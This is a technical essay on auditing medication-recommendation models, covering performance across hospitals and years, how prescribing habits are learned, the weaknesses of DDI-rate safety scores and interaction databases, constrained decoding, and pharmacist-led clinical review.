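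Azam and Singh trained a model to predict blood pressure from MIMIC-III records and tested it on eICU. Their eICU data lacked six variables for drugs such as diuretics and beta blockers. They measured accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every patient. The R² of a model with 22 variables, some of which they had to fill in for eICU, fell from 0.248 on MIMIC-III to −0.024 on eICU. A model trained on only the 16 variables that both collections record also fell, from 0.214 to −0.115, so missing variables can't be the whole explanation.

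Azam and Singh conclude that the 16-variable model transferred worse, but its typical error on eICU was smaller than the other model's (17.32 mmHg against 18.69). It could have a smaller error and a worse R² only if blood pressure varied less among the patients it was tested on, so the two R² values aren't directly comparable. An auditor who repeats this experiment should score both models on the same patients.

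To separate patients from prescribing, the auditor can reweight Hospital B's patients until they resemble Hospital A's. This takes a classifier that estimates which hospital a patient came from, using age, diagnoses and test results but not drugs. With equal numbers from each hospital, a patient at B has the weight

P(A) / P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the classifier's probabilities for the two hospitals. A patient at B who has an 80% probability of coming from A counts four times (0.8/0.2), and one with a 20% probability counts a quarter. The weighted average F1 then estimates how the model would score if B's doctors treated A's mix of patients.

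Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, applied this kind of matching to a model of 30-day mortality after heart-valve implants. They used data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals and held out one hospital at a time for testing. The model did worse at four of the hospitals than in internal tests. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of them, which suggests that differences between patients were the main cause. The gap persisted at the fourth, where doctors inserted the valve through the groin in 55.8% of patients, compared with 80.2% to 95.3% at the other hospitals. Matching can adjust for this recorded difference, but not for unrecorded differences that may go with it.

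The auditor can reweight in both directions to fill in a table like this one, which is invented and assumes that both hospitals already code the same way.

| Average F1 | Hospital A's prescribing | Hospital B's prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's patients | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hospital B's patients | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Performance falls by 0.18 in total. Changing the patients lowers it by 0.05 if done first and by 0.08 if done after changing the prescribing, an average of 0.065. Changing the prescribing lowers it by 0.10 if done first and by 0.13 if done second, an average of 0.115. The two averages add up to 0.18. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses this averaging rule, known as the Shapley value, to divide a change in performance among any number of causes.

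Zhang and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the causal structure is known and that every relevant variable is recorded. If B's patients are sicker in a way that neither hospital records, the extra drugs will be wrongly attributed to differences in prescribing. The hospitals must also overlap in the kinds of patients they treat. If B has a transplant unit and A does not, reweighting A's patients cannot show how A's doctors would have treated transplant patients.

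The auditor can then find out how much of the prescribing part comes from the drug pairs that clinicians have already marked as doubtful. One way is to recalculate F1 at both hospitals without the drugs in those pairs. If most of the fall disappears, the pairs are a likely cause. The auditor should also repeat the companion-drug edits on the new hospital's records, because a model's reliance on past treatment can be stronger there. For example, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tested two sepsis-treatment models on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. The model that relied on correlations with past treatments was ten times as sensitive in the audit as the other, a wider gap than on the original data.

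### Why lower agreement does not identify the better hospital

In the invented heparin example, the model's precision fell at the second hospital because doctors there were right to give fewer patients an acid suppressant. But precision can also fall when the model's recommendations are right. Suppose a developer trains a model at a children's hospital that usually adds an anti-inflammatory painkiller to opioids for sickle-cell pain, and an auditor tests it at one that rarely does. Agreement between the model's recommendations and doctors' prescriptions would fall sharply, even though guidelines support adding the painkiller.

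Training a model locally can't settle the matter either, because a local model will usually agree better with local prescribing records partly by having learned local prescribing habits.

The auditor needs a standard from outside both hospitals. One practical standard is the judgment of pharmacists, who review a sample of the drugs on which the model and the hospital disagree and say whether each is appropriate, without knowing which ones the model recommended. The sample should include some drugs on which the two agree, since both can be wrong. A simple comparison of patient outcomes would be misleading, because sicker patients receive more drugs and do worse whatever their doctors prescribe.

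### LAMO's test on eICU

Zhao and colleagues also tested their language model, LAMO, on data from later years and other hospitals. LAMO is LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, trained further on MIMIC-III prescriptions. They compared it with conventional recommenders and with language models without this training. The table shows some of their results on MIMIC-III, where the average visit had 22.93 recorded drugs.

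| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Drugs recommended per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, without further training | 0.281 | 0.166 | 0.999 | 150.9 |
| GPT-3.5, without further training | 0.340 | 0.265 | 0.592 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4, without further training | 0.354 | 0.235 | 0.825 | 85.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.493 | 0.619 | 0.437 | 16.7 |
| RAREMed | 0.579 | 0.580 | 0.606 | 23.5 |
| LAMO | 0.629 | 0.637 | 0.649 | 23.7 |

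Every model tested did worse on eICU than on MIMIC-III. LAMO was still the best, and Zhao and colleagues describe GPT-4 as the strongest of the others. This is surprising, because GPT-4 was far behind the conventional recommenders on MIMIC-III. It's hard to say how much worse the conventional recommenders did on eICU, because the researchers plot the scores without stating them in the text and compare only some "representative models".

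Differences in coding are the most likely explanation. A conventional recommender treats each diagnosis code as an arbitrary symbol, so it can't use a code that was absent from its training data. GPT-4 and LAMO take the names of diagnoses as input, and a name such as "type II diabetes" means the same in any hospital. In another experiment, replacing the short disease names in LAMO's input with code numbers lowered its F1 on MIMIC-III from 0.629 to 0.435, which supports this explanation.

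The conventional models may also have learned Boston's prescribing habits, which would be less useful elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues didn't train GPT-4 on Boston's prescriptions, so it had fewer of these habits. LAMO came first even though they trained it on those prescriptions. Boston's habits could have hurt its performance, but not by enough to cancel the benefits of its training.

It's also possible that GPT-4 came second with a poor score. LLaMA-3 recommended almost all of the 151 candidate drugs to every patient and still had an F1 of 0.281 on MIMIC-III, so a model can get a score like that just by recommending long lists. If the conventional models scored lower on eICU than such lists would, GPT-4 could have beaten them without making better clinical choices.

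To help decide between these explanations, the researchers could give the conventional models eICU diagnoses translated into MIMIC-III codes and add a fixed list of common drugs as a comparison. The current result is a good reason to check the coding before blaming prescribing habits, but it is weak support for using an untrained language model at a new hospital.

Zhao and colleagues also tested LAMO on drugs that were missing from its training data. It did well when the new drug belonged to the same group as the training drugs, such as bronchodilators or psychiatric drugs, and less well across groups. This could be because drugs in a group share an indication, or because they were recorded from the same orders. Nutritional supplements were one of the groups, and a sample patient history in the study lists biotin, riboflavin, thiamine, niacin and five other vitamins as separate drugs, though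 they probably came from one multivitamin. A model trained on riboflavin could then do well on biotin because the same orders produced both labels.

### Later years at the same hospital

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on later years using MIMIC-IV, which covers 2008 to 2019 at the same Boston hospital. All the models became less accurate over time, but LAMO's lead over RAREMed grew. The records also changed considerably during this period.

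| Period | Patients | Visits | Diagnoses per visit | Procedures per visit | Drugs per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2,262 | 5,915 | 11.74 | 2.33 | 14.37 |
| 2011–2013 | 1,220 | 2,772 | 11.72 | 2.21 | 13.57 |
| 2014–2016 | 964 | 1,917 | 12.75 | 2.17 | 11.93 |
| 2017–2019 | 538 | 1,009 | 13.03 | 1.99 | 9.47 |

The number of recorded drugs fell by about a third, and this alone can lower F1. Suppose a model recommends 14.37 drugs per visit throughout, and these always include 63% of the recorded drugs. It gets about nine right in the first period, for an F1 of 0.63, and about six right in the last, for an F1 of 0.50. (These figures are approximate because the calculation uses averages.) The auditor should therefore report, for each year, how many drugs the model recommends per visit beside how many were recorded.

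It isn't clear why the number fell. Patients had slightly more diagnoses in the later periods, so their records don't suggest they were healthier. Doctors may have prescribed less, or the data processing may have dropped newer drugs without a matching code. The hospital also switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international disease codes during these years, which would make models that rely on code numbers perform worse. The switch may be one reason LAMO's lead grew.

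Two features of the test make the decline harder to interpret. First, MIMIC-III runs to 2012 and overlaps with the first years of MIMIC-IV, so some patients may be in both. If so, the models were trained on some of the test records from the earliest period, which would make the later decline look steeper. Second, the researchers grouped patients by a date range assigned to each patient, not by visit date, so a patient in the 2008–2010 group may have visits from later years. An auditor with access to the hospital's real dates can avoid both problems.

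*HADRec* (2026), a recommender that combines a language model with the chemical structures of drugs, was tested more recently on the same two collections. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-III and then continued training it on MIMIC-IV. It reached an F1 of 0.590, compared with 0.641 for a version trained only on MIMIC-IV and 0.599 for simple logistic regression, also trained on MIMIC-IV. Both collections come from one hospital, so the test is better evidence about the passage of time than about other hospitals, although the paper calls it multi-center validation. The evidence about time is also limited because the model wasn't frozen. Further training on the newer records should have helped it adapt, so the low score may come from the training procedure as well as from changes in the data.

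Testing HADRec at another hospital would be particularly useful. In one case study, its developers removed either diabetes or high blood pressure from a patient's record. The model correctly stopped recommending insulin when diabetes was removed. It recommended laxatives, potassium and mouth-care products in every version of the record, which the developers interpret as routine care for very ill patients. They may be right, but routines can differ between hospitals, and a test within one hospital won't show whether the model has learned what these patients generally need or what that hospital usually prescribes.

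### Overprescribing by untrained language models

GPT-4 recommended almost 86 drugs per visit on MIMIC-III. These included about 19 of the 23 recorded drugs. The other 67 or so were roughly half of the candidate drugs that doctors had not prescribed.

Part of the reason is that the researchers asked GPT-4 about each candidate drug separately. It had to answer yes or no to whether the drug was "effective and safe for the patient". Several similar painkillers may each be effective and safe, but a patient doesn't need them all, and GPT-4 had no way to reject one for duplicating another it had already approved. Lack of medical knowledge is a less likely cause, because in a separate test GPT-4 was right 91% of the time about whether a drug was suitable or unsuitable for a disease.

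LAMO answered the same kind of question but recommended only 23.7 drugs per visit, because it learned in training how often the recorded answer is yes. This solves the problem of long lists at the training hospital. At a hospital that prescribes half as many drugs, a model could still recommend as many as before, and an auditor might mistake the extra drugs for poor clinical judgement.

The GPT-4 version in this test dates from June 2023, and newer models have more knowledge of prescribing. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compared language models with hospital pharmacists on single-choice questions about reviewing prescriptions. Grok 4 answered 94.1% correctly, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 92.2%, all above the best group of pharmacists. But these questions, like those in Chen and colleagues' RxEval, offer a short list of options, so a model never has to decide how long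 a patient's whole drug list should be.

Models that have to write the whole prescription still tend to add too much. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4 used more ingredients and higher total doses than physicians, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick stayed closer to the physicians. Herbal prescriptions are a different task, so this is only indirect evidence about hospital drugs. In Kang and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-III, GPT-5 without further training scored well below logistic regression. Models have improved since then, so a hospital considering a current one should measure how long the model's lists are for the hospital's own patients. It should ask the model for a complete list as well as for separate yes-or-no answers.

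### A Taiwanese model in Boston

A model can also perform well in a health system other than the one it was built on. Chin and colleagues took a model built on 1.34 billion outpatient prescriptions from Taiwan and tested it on prescriptions from two Boston hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General. The model checks whether the diagnoses and other drugs on a prescription explain each drug, and it flags the prescription if they don't. It doesn't recommend drugs.

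To do this, it gives every diagnosis-drug pair a score, Q, which works much like lift. A Q above 1 counts as a positive association. The developers calculated Q separately for men and women and for each five-year age group, so that a pattern in older men, for instance, wouldn't be used to explain a young woman's prescription.

The model also has a rule against "pseudo-associations". Many people with type 2 diabetes also have high blood pressure, so insulin is associated with high blood pressure without treating it. If insulin has a Q of 6 with diabetes and 1.8 with high blood pressure (both numbers are invented), both are above the threshold, but the model keeps only the association with the highest Q, the one with diabetes.

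The effect of this rule depends on which diagnoses compete. If all possible diagnoses compete, a drug with two real indications loses one of them, as a beta blocker might lose either heart failure or high blood pressure. If only the diagnoses on the prescription compete, the model can still link insulin to high blood pressure in a patient whose diabetes nobody recorded. The rule also applies only to links between diagnoses and drugs, but the model uses links between drugs too, so two drugs from one order set could still support each other.

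For comparison, Chin and colleagues built a local model from 607,572 Boston prescriptions and a hybrid that combined associations from both places. Two physicians reviewed 600 other Boston prescriptions with the clinical notes from the same visits. The team excluded four because a reviewer was too unsure, and the physicians judged 232 of the remaining 596 to contain at least one unexplained drug. These are the results at the default threshold of 1.

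| Model | Accuracy | Unexplained prescriptions flagged | Explained prescriptions left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese | 79% | 88% | 74% |
| Local | 77% | 81% | 75% |
| Hybrid | 85% | 76% | 91% |

The Taiwanese model did about as well as the local one, despite the different health system. This is encouraging, and the standard was better than in most tests of recommenders because physicians judged the prescriptions, which are usually assumed to be correct. But the task was easier in some ways, because the patients were outpatients with only a few drugs each and the model didn't have to choose a treatment. The Taiwanese model's training set was also about 2,200 times as large as the local model's, so size may have made up for differences in clinical practice.

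The way the researchers chose the 600 prescriptions may have made the Taiwanese model look too good. They ran it on 60,000 prescriptions, then sampled 300 that it had flagged and 300 that it had not. In the sample, 68% of the flagged prescriptions and about 10% of the unflagged ones had an unexplained drug. Suppose that in ordinary use the model flags 100 of every 1,000 prescriptions. It would be right about 68 of them, but would miss about 90 prescriptions with an unexplained drug among the other 900. It would therefore find only 43% of the prescriptions with an unexplained drug (68 of 158), compared with 88% in the sample. Chin and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and plan a test on ordinary prescriptions.

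An unexplained drug isn't always a mistake. One prescription that the physicians marked as unexplained was for a man who came in about his epilepsy drugs. His list also included methotrexate, hydroxychloroquine and folic acid, a common combination for rheumatoid arthritis. He may well have had arthritis that nobody coded at that visit. In such a case the diagnosis list needs completing, and stopping the drugs could harm the patient.

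The hybrid's gain came from raising fewer alerts. It did not flag 62 prescriptions that the Taiwanese model had flagged and the physicians considered explained, but it also missed 27 flagged prescriptions that they considered unexplained. Opioids were the most common drugs in both groups, which Chin and colleagues attribute to different opioid prescribing in Taiwan and the US. Opioids were also the most common drugs among the unexplained prescriptions that could cause serious harm. Adding Boston's records seems to have made the model more accurate overall, but also less likely to flag some local prescribing that Boston's own physicians could not justify from the notes. A hospital that adds its own data to an outside model should therefore have clinicians review the alerts that the combined model no longer raises.

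## Judging whether the recommended drugs are safe

The physicians who reviewed the Boston prescriptions for Chin and colleagues judged whether a patient's diagnoses and other drugs explained each drug. Their judgments don't establish whether a drug is safe, because a drug with a clear indication can still damage the kidneys and an unexplained vitamin may be harmless. Once an auditor knows which drug pairs a model relies on, they need to work out what would happen to patients if clinicians followed its recommendations.

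### Five kinds of harm

A learned prescribing habit can harm a patient in five ways. The last column of the table refers to the DDI rate, the usual safety score for medication recommenders.

| Harm | Example | Does the DDI rate count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Needless drug | An acid suppressant for a patient on heparin who has no particular risk of stomach bleeding | Only if the drug has a listed interaction |
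| Omitted drug | Methotrexate without folic acid, which reduces its side effects | No |
| Duplicate | Heparin and enoxaparin together | No, if the two share a code |
| Interaction | Methotrexate with naproxen | Yes, if the pair is on the list |
| Drug unsuited to the patient | Verapamil in heart failure, enoxaparin in severe kidney disease, or amoxicillin despite a penicillin allergy | No |

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that preventable medication harm affects about 5% of patients and that more than a quarter of these events are severe or life-threatening. These totals don't show how many errors began as a habit, nor do they separate the five kinds of harm, for which the individual evidence is patchier.

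The evidence on needless drugs mostly concerns how often they are prescribed. For instance, the Lebanese survey of acid suppressants counted patients who did not meet the criteria for the drug but did not count how many the drug had injured.

Omissions are also easier to count than to link to injuries. Normand and colleagues searched the records of 200,000 adults in north-west England and found 493 who had taken methotrexate without folic acid for at least two weeks at some point since 2020. A recommender trained on records with such omissions could learn to leave folic acid out.

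Duplicates are harder to judge because some are deliberate. A 56-year-old woman in the NHS study had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg. The tested language model recommended stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third.

The evidence of harm is more direct for some interactions. At Stanford University Hospital, 9.3% of 932 patients who took a thiazide diuretic with an SSRI antidepressant had a prolonged QT interval, an electrical change in the heart that can precede dangerous rhythms. The figure was 6.5% for patients on a thiazide alone and 4.8% for those on an SSRI alone. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, race and other drugs, although patients who need both drugs may differ in unrecorded ways.

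Drugs that don't suit the patient's disease are common in ordinary prescribing. In the same 200,000 records, 2,279 patients with asthma had at some point taken a beta blocker, which can narrow the airways. Models can make this kind of mistake too. Chen and colleagues found that even leading models may overlook details stated in the patient's record.

### The DDI rate

Most papers on medication recommendation measure only interactions, as the share of drug pairs that appear on a list of known ones. For a set of *n* drugs,

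DDI rate = listed pairs in the set / [ *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ].

A set of 22 drugs contains 22 × 21/2 = 231 pairs, so a rate of 0.07 means about 16 listed interactions for one patient.

Flagged drug pairs in a recommendation are less alarming than they sound because the lists used to flag them are long. One list that researchers commonly use with MIMIC-III flags 1,425 of the 11,325 possible pairs among 151 drug classes, so classes picked at random would have a flagged-pair rate of about 0.126.

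Because the rate is a share of all drug pairs, it can improve when a prescription gets worse. Suppose a patient takes ten drugs with five listed interactions, a rate of 5/45, or 0.111. If a model adds five needless drugs that have no listed interactions, the rate drops to 5/105, or 0.048, even though the patient still has all five interactions.

The rate also hides the effect of very long lists. An untrained language model, GPT-4, recommended 86 drugs on average. A list of that length contains 3,655 pairs, so the same rate of 0.07 would mean 256 listed interactions instead of 16. Leaving out necessary drugs can also lower the rate, and Saxena and Shibata attribute the lowest rate in their comparison to a version that recommended too little. A buyer should ask for the number of interactions per patient and the length of the list as well as the rate.

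### What the interaction list leaves out

The usual list of drug interactions gives each pair one of two values. Yang and colleagues enter 1 for a pair with a reported interaction and 0 for what they call "a safe co-prescription". A pair that nobody has studied therefore counts as safe. According to *GRAIN* (2026), which presents a recommender that works with active ingredients, a low interaction rate is evidence that a model avoids known risks, but not that its recommendations are safe in general.

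A list of ones and zeros also gives a mild interaction the same weight as a lethal one. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) gives minor interactions a weight of 0.1, moderate ones 0.4 and severe ones 1.0, then divides the total by the number of pairs. This is better, but the average can still hide a dangerous pair. For 22 drugs, one severe and 15 minor interactions score 2.5/231, or 0.011, the same as 25 minor ones.

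*MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that conduct medical consultations, counts only drug pairs labelled major or contraindicated. It separately scores the share of drugs that conflict with the patient's condition, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers in advanced kidney disease. Both changes are worth copying, but its interaction database also draws on statistics about how often clinicians prescribe drugs together. If a common pair gets a lower severity grade because it is common, the grade will reflect the same prescribing habits the auditor is trying to detect.

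Clinicians give some interacting pairs on purpose and monitor the patient. For example, warfarin with an antibiotic may be acceptable with extra clotting tests. Chok and colleagues left the DDI rate out of their main results partly because many listed pairs appear in real MIMIC prescriptions. In an appendix, they also report an adjusted rate that ignores any listed pair found in the test prescriptions. On MIMIC-III, their model's ordinary rate was 0.0782 and its adjusted rate was 0.0002, so clinicians had prescribed nearly all the flagged pairs to at least one patient.

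The adjustment can change which model looks safer. On MIMIC-IV, GAMENet had a lower ordinary rate than Carmen (0.077 against 0.094), but its adjusted rate was more than six times Carmen's. The ordinary rate counts some justified pairs against a model, but the adjusted rate is also a poor test of safety, because it ignores any pair the hospital has prescribed even once. If one patient received linezolid with an antidepressant in an emergency, a model could recommend the pair to every patient without raising its adjusted rate.

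The drug codes don't include dose or route. Chen and colleagues give the example of methotrexate, which treats rheumatoid arthritis at low oral doses and cancer at high intravenous doses. Both uses have the same code, although the risks of combining methotrexate with another drug differ greatly between them.

Grouping drugs by class removes still more information. Because heparin and enoxaparin share a code at ATC level 3, a model can't reject enoxaparin for a patient with severe kidney disease without also rejecting heparin. If a clinician orders both, the benchmark records one class and doesn't show the duplication. Warfarin and low-dose aspirin also belong to this class. Together they can cause serious bleeding, but a list of interactions between different classes can't include this pair. Grouping can also overstate risk. If a developer flags two classes whenever any of their members interact,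 harmless pairs from those classes count as interactions.

### How TWOSIDES was built

Many recommenders get their interaction list from TWOSIDES, a public database of side effects associated with pairs of drugs. Its developers started with about 1.85 million reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and drug companies had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. They looked for events that appeared more often in reports listing both drugs than in comparable reports, and removed events that either drug alone could explain. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* reports that this left 868,221 associations between 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 kinds of event. According to the same paper, these associations should not be treated as causal, since clinical studies have probably not confirmed most of them.

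The reports are a biased sample because people choose what to report. More than 18,000 reports in 2006 linked the painkiller rofecoxib to heart attacks, probably because of heavy media coverage. The reports also don't show how many people took a drug without trouble.

Co-prescription can create false interactions in such data. Suppose a hospital's order set contains heparin, an acid suppressant and an opioid, and only the opioid causes confusion. Suppose also that confusion appears in 10% of reports that list the opioid and 1% of those that don't, and that the opioid is on 80% of reports that list both heparin and the acid suppressant but 20% of other reports. Confusion then appears in 8.2% of reports that list both drugs (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%) and 2.8% of the others. The pair seems to triple the risk, although neither drug affects it. Removing events that either drug could explain won't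 necessarily help, because the opioid causes the confusion.

The developers of TWOSIDES found that drugs often reported alongside a known cause of an event were about 56 times as likely to acquire a false association with it. To reduce this bias, they compared reports that listed similar indications and similar other drugs. According to *Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations*, this matching can filter out about half of the false associations. But the developers measured that reduction on single drugs and used a modified, faster method for pairs, so the share of false associations among pairs could differ.

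The same order set can therefore affect both the model and its safety score. The model may learn to recommend the acid suppressant because of heparin, while the interaction list may flag the two drugs because patients often took them with an opioid. A penalty for listed interactions would then discourage this pair for a reason unrelated to its safety, and it could also discourage pairs that patients need. Before relying on the list, an auditor should have a pharmacist check its most frequently flagged pairs against product labels and a clinical interaction reference.

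### Keeping listed interactions under a cap

A developer can use the list to restrict a finished model's recommendations. The simplest way is to remove one drug from each interacting pair until the rate of such pairs is low enough, but an early removal can force worse ones later. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step-by-step repair with exact safety-constrained decoding, which chooses the whole set of drugs at once.

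The method starts with a fixed score *sᵢ* for each drug, in this case from FLAME, the model presented in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*. It sets *xᵢ* to 1 if drug *i* is in the set and 0 otherwise, and solves

maximise Σ *sᵢxᵢ*, subject to Σ *xᵢ* = *K* and Σ *xᵢxⱼ* ≤ *B*,

where the last sum covers only listed pairs. *K* is the number of drugs that the model would have recommended anyway. *B* is the largest number of listed interactions allowed, which is the chosen DDI rate multiplied by *K*(*K* − 1)/2 and rounded to a whole number.

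For example, suppose a model has to choose two drugs with no listed interaction between them. Drug A scores 0.9 and interacts with B and C, which score 0.8 each. Drug D scores 0.3 and interacts with nothing. Step-by-step repair starts with A and B, removes B because it has the lower score, and can then add only D, for a total of 1.2. The exact method picks B and C, for a total of 1.6.

For every visit in the study, the solver proved that no other set of the same size within the limit had a higher total score. The table shows the results on MIMIC-III, where the average set had 26.78 drugs.

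| Cap on the DDI rate | Rate reached by the exact method | Jaccard, simplest repair | Jaccard, best repair | Jaccard, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | 0.118 | 0.411 | 0.419 | 0.421 |
| 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.379 | 0.396 | 0.403 |

Tightening the cap from 0.136 to 0.080 lowers the exact method's Jaccard score by 0.018. Its advantage over the best repair method is small but consistent, growing from 0.002 to 0.006. The caps are generous. Even the 0.080 cap allows up to 28 listed interactions in a set of 27 drugs, and the loosest cap is above the rate that random selection would produce.

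Agreement fell only slightly, even though the recommendations changed a fair amount. At the strictest cap, the exact method replaced about 3.4 drugs per visit, or one in eight. On average, 1.36 of the drugs removed per visit were on the patient's record, compared with only 0.80 of the replacements. Agarwal and colleagues kept the size of the set fixed to make the comparison fair, so every removed drug needed a replacement. In a hospital, this rule would tend to make the model add needless drugs because they have no listed interactions.

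The guarantee also depends entirely on the list and the scores. If drug A in the small example is an anticoagulant for a clot in the lung, leaving it out could kill the patient, but the solver uses only its score. If a companion drug has inflated the score of an acid suppressant, the solver uses the inflated score. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that the resulting sets are clinically safe, and they note that the cap does not account for severity, dose, timing, indication, allergies or organ function.

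The method would be more useful with rules written by pharmacists. A hospital could forbid a dangerous pair (*xᵢ* + *xⱼ* ≤ 1), exclude a drug the patient is allergic to (*xᵢ* = 0), or require folic acid whenever the set includes methotrexate. It could also allow the set to have fewer drugs. The solver would always enforce these rules if the patient's allergy or kidney disease is on record.

### Setting up a clinical review

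No list covers all five harms, so someone with clinical training has to read a sample of the recommendations. The sample should include recommendations for randomly chosen patients, for patients with the doubtful drug pairs found earlier, and for patients given high-risk recommendations such as anticoagulants. Reviewers need each patient's record as it stood at the time of the decision, including kidney function, allergies, doses and routes.

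Pharmacists are well suited to this work. Before they see any recommendations, they should write down what they think the patient needs, which makes omissions easier to spot. They then get a single list of the model's drugs and the hospital's, without labels showing which is which. For each drug, they record the indication or note that there is none, check for the other harms, and grade the worst likely result if a clinician followed the recommendation. Normand and colleagues adapted a World Health Organization scale for this purpose, with grades of none, mild, moderate, severe and death.

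At least two pharmacists should review each case independently, because agreement between them limits how much anyone can conclude. Raw agreement is misleading when most drugs are safe, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Suppose two pharmacists review 200 drugs and each marks 20 as unsafe, with 12 drugs marked by both. They agree on 184 drugs, or 92%. By chance alone they would agree on 82%, so kappa is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. The more telling figure is that they agreed on only 12 of the 28 drugs that either of them considered unsafe. A third reviewer can settle the other 16, but the report should also give the original disagreement.

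One study shows why the sample has to be large. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*, built ATLAS, a system that checks drugs against guidelines and asks for missing patient information. Three clinicians compared it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 40 test cases, without knowing which system had produced each answer, and rated correctness, safety, completeness, practicality and evidence. ATLAS averaged higher on all five, including 4.35 against 4.12 out of 5 for safety.

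The clinicians found, by majority vote, potentially unsafe advice in one ATLAS case and two Gemini cases. With 40 cases, the 95% Wilson intervals are 0.4% to 13% for ATLAS and 1.4% to 17% for Gemini, so the study can't show which system gives potentially unsafe advice less often. Majority voting may also discard a warning from the only reviewer who noticed a real danger. A single credible warning of severe harm should be enough to trigger a discussion.

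The clinicians' review also showed that automatic scoring can miss unsafe recommendations. The clinicians found one by ATLAS among the 40 cases, while the automatic evaluator had found none in either of the two much larger test sets from which those cases came.

Even if reviewers find no severe harm in *n* patients, it could still occur, with an upper 95% limit on its frequency of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 patients, that limit is 1%, or ten severe harms per 1,000 patients. A hospital can get a tighter limit for its most dangerous drugs by reviewing more of the patients who would receive them.

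### The NHS evaluation

Normand and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what clinicians find when they review a language model's advice for real patients. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with coded primary-care records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The model had to find problems in a patient's existing prescriptions and propose what to do about them, rather than recommend a full set of drugs. One clinician with experience in medication safety then reviewed the results for 277 patients.

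The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all 206. It also correctly left 59 of the other 71 patients unflagged. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct action in 71 of those 121. Counting these 71 and the 59 it correctly left unflagged, the model was entirely right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

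Of the 178 failures the researchers counted, 25 were errors of medical fact, such as mistaking a heart drug for an opioid. The other 153 came from misjudging the patient's situation or how care works in practice. For example, the model recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart all four heart drugs she had stopped nine months earlier. A recommender that has learned which drugs usually go with heart disease could easily make the same mistake.

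The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. In the one failure that could have caused severe harm, the model correctly flagged verapamil as unsuitable in heart failure, but recommended stopping it immediately in a patient who probably needed it to control her heart rate. An auditor should therefore grade the harm from removing a drug as well as from adding one. These grades may not apply to hospital recommenders, because there is usually more time to correct a mistake in a long-term prescription than in urgent treatment.

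The clinician saw the model's answers during the review, which may have encouraged agreement. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran the model ten times per patient and calculated a maximum accuracy of 87.8% from how often it repeated its decisions. They attributed the gap between this and the observed 95.7% to the influence of the model's answers on the clinician. This estimate is uncertain because accuracy can exceed consistency without any such influence. If a model is right 90% of the time on every patient, independently on each run, two runs will agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But the concern is reasonable, and the perfect detection rate especially needs confirmation from a blinded review.

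### What the NHS results mean for automatic scoring

The study also tested simple safety rules, which many developers would like to use as an automatic standard. Computer queries flagged patients with known prescribing risks, and the clinician judged that 51 of the 73 flags (69.9%) called for action.

| Rule | Flags reviewed | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem or verapamil with heart failure | 6 | 6 |
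| Anti-inflammatory painkiller with peptic ulcer | 9 | 9 |
| Methotrexate without folic acid | 9 | 7 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 10 | 7 |
| Combined hormonal contraceptive with severe obesity | 9 | 6 |
| Beta blocker with asthma | 10 | 6 |
| Antipsychotic with dementia | 9 | 5 |
| Methotrexate without a liver test | 10 | 5 |

(The rows add up to 72 flags, one fewer than the published total.)

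With 73 flags, the 95% interval for agreement is 59% to 79%, and another clinician might have judged some cases differently. The records also lacked free-text notes that might have explained some of the prescriptions. Still, the result is a serious problem for scoring models by rules alone. On these cases, a model that matched the clinician's judgment perfectly would score only 69.9%, while one that repeated the rules would score 100% and raise 22 alerts the clinician considered unnecessary.

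The flags were better at finding patients who needed attention than at identifying what was wrong. In 20 of the 22 cases where the clinician rejected the flag, the same patient had a different problem. The rules are therefore a good way to choose patients for review. The two rules whose flags the clinician always agreed with are also reasonable candidates for automatic warnings, although 15 cases are too few to be sure.

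Later prescriptions are also a poor automatic standard for judging safety. Normand and colleagues compared medication reviews coded as finding a problem to those coded as finding none. Within three months, 30.8% of medications had changed in the first group and 30.2% in the second, so a later change is almost no evidence of whether the original prescription was unsafe.

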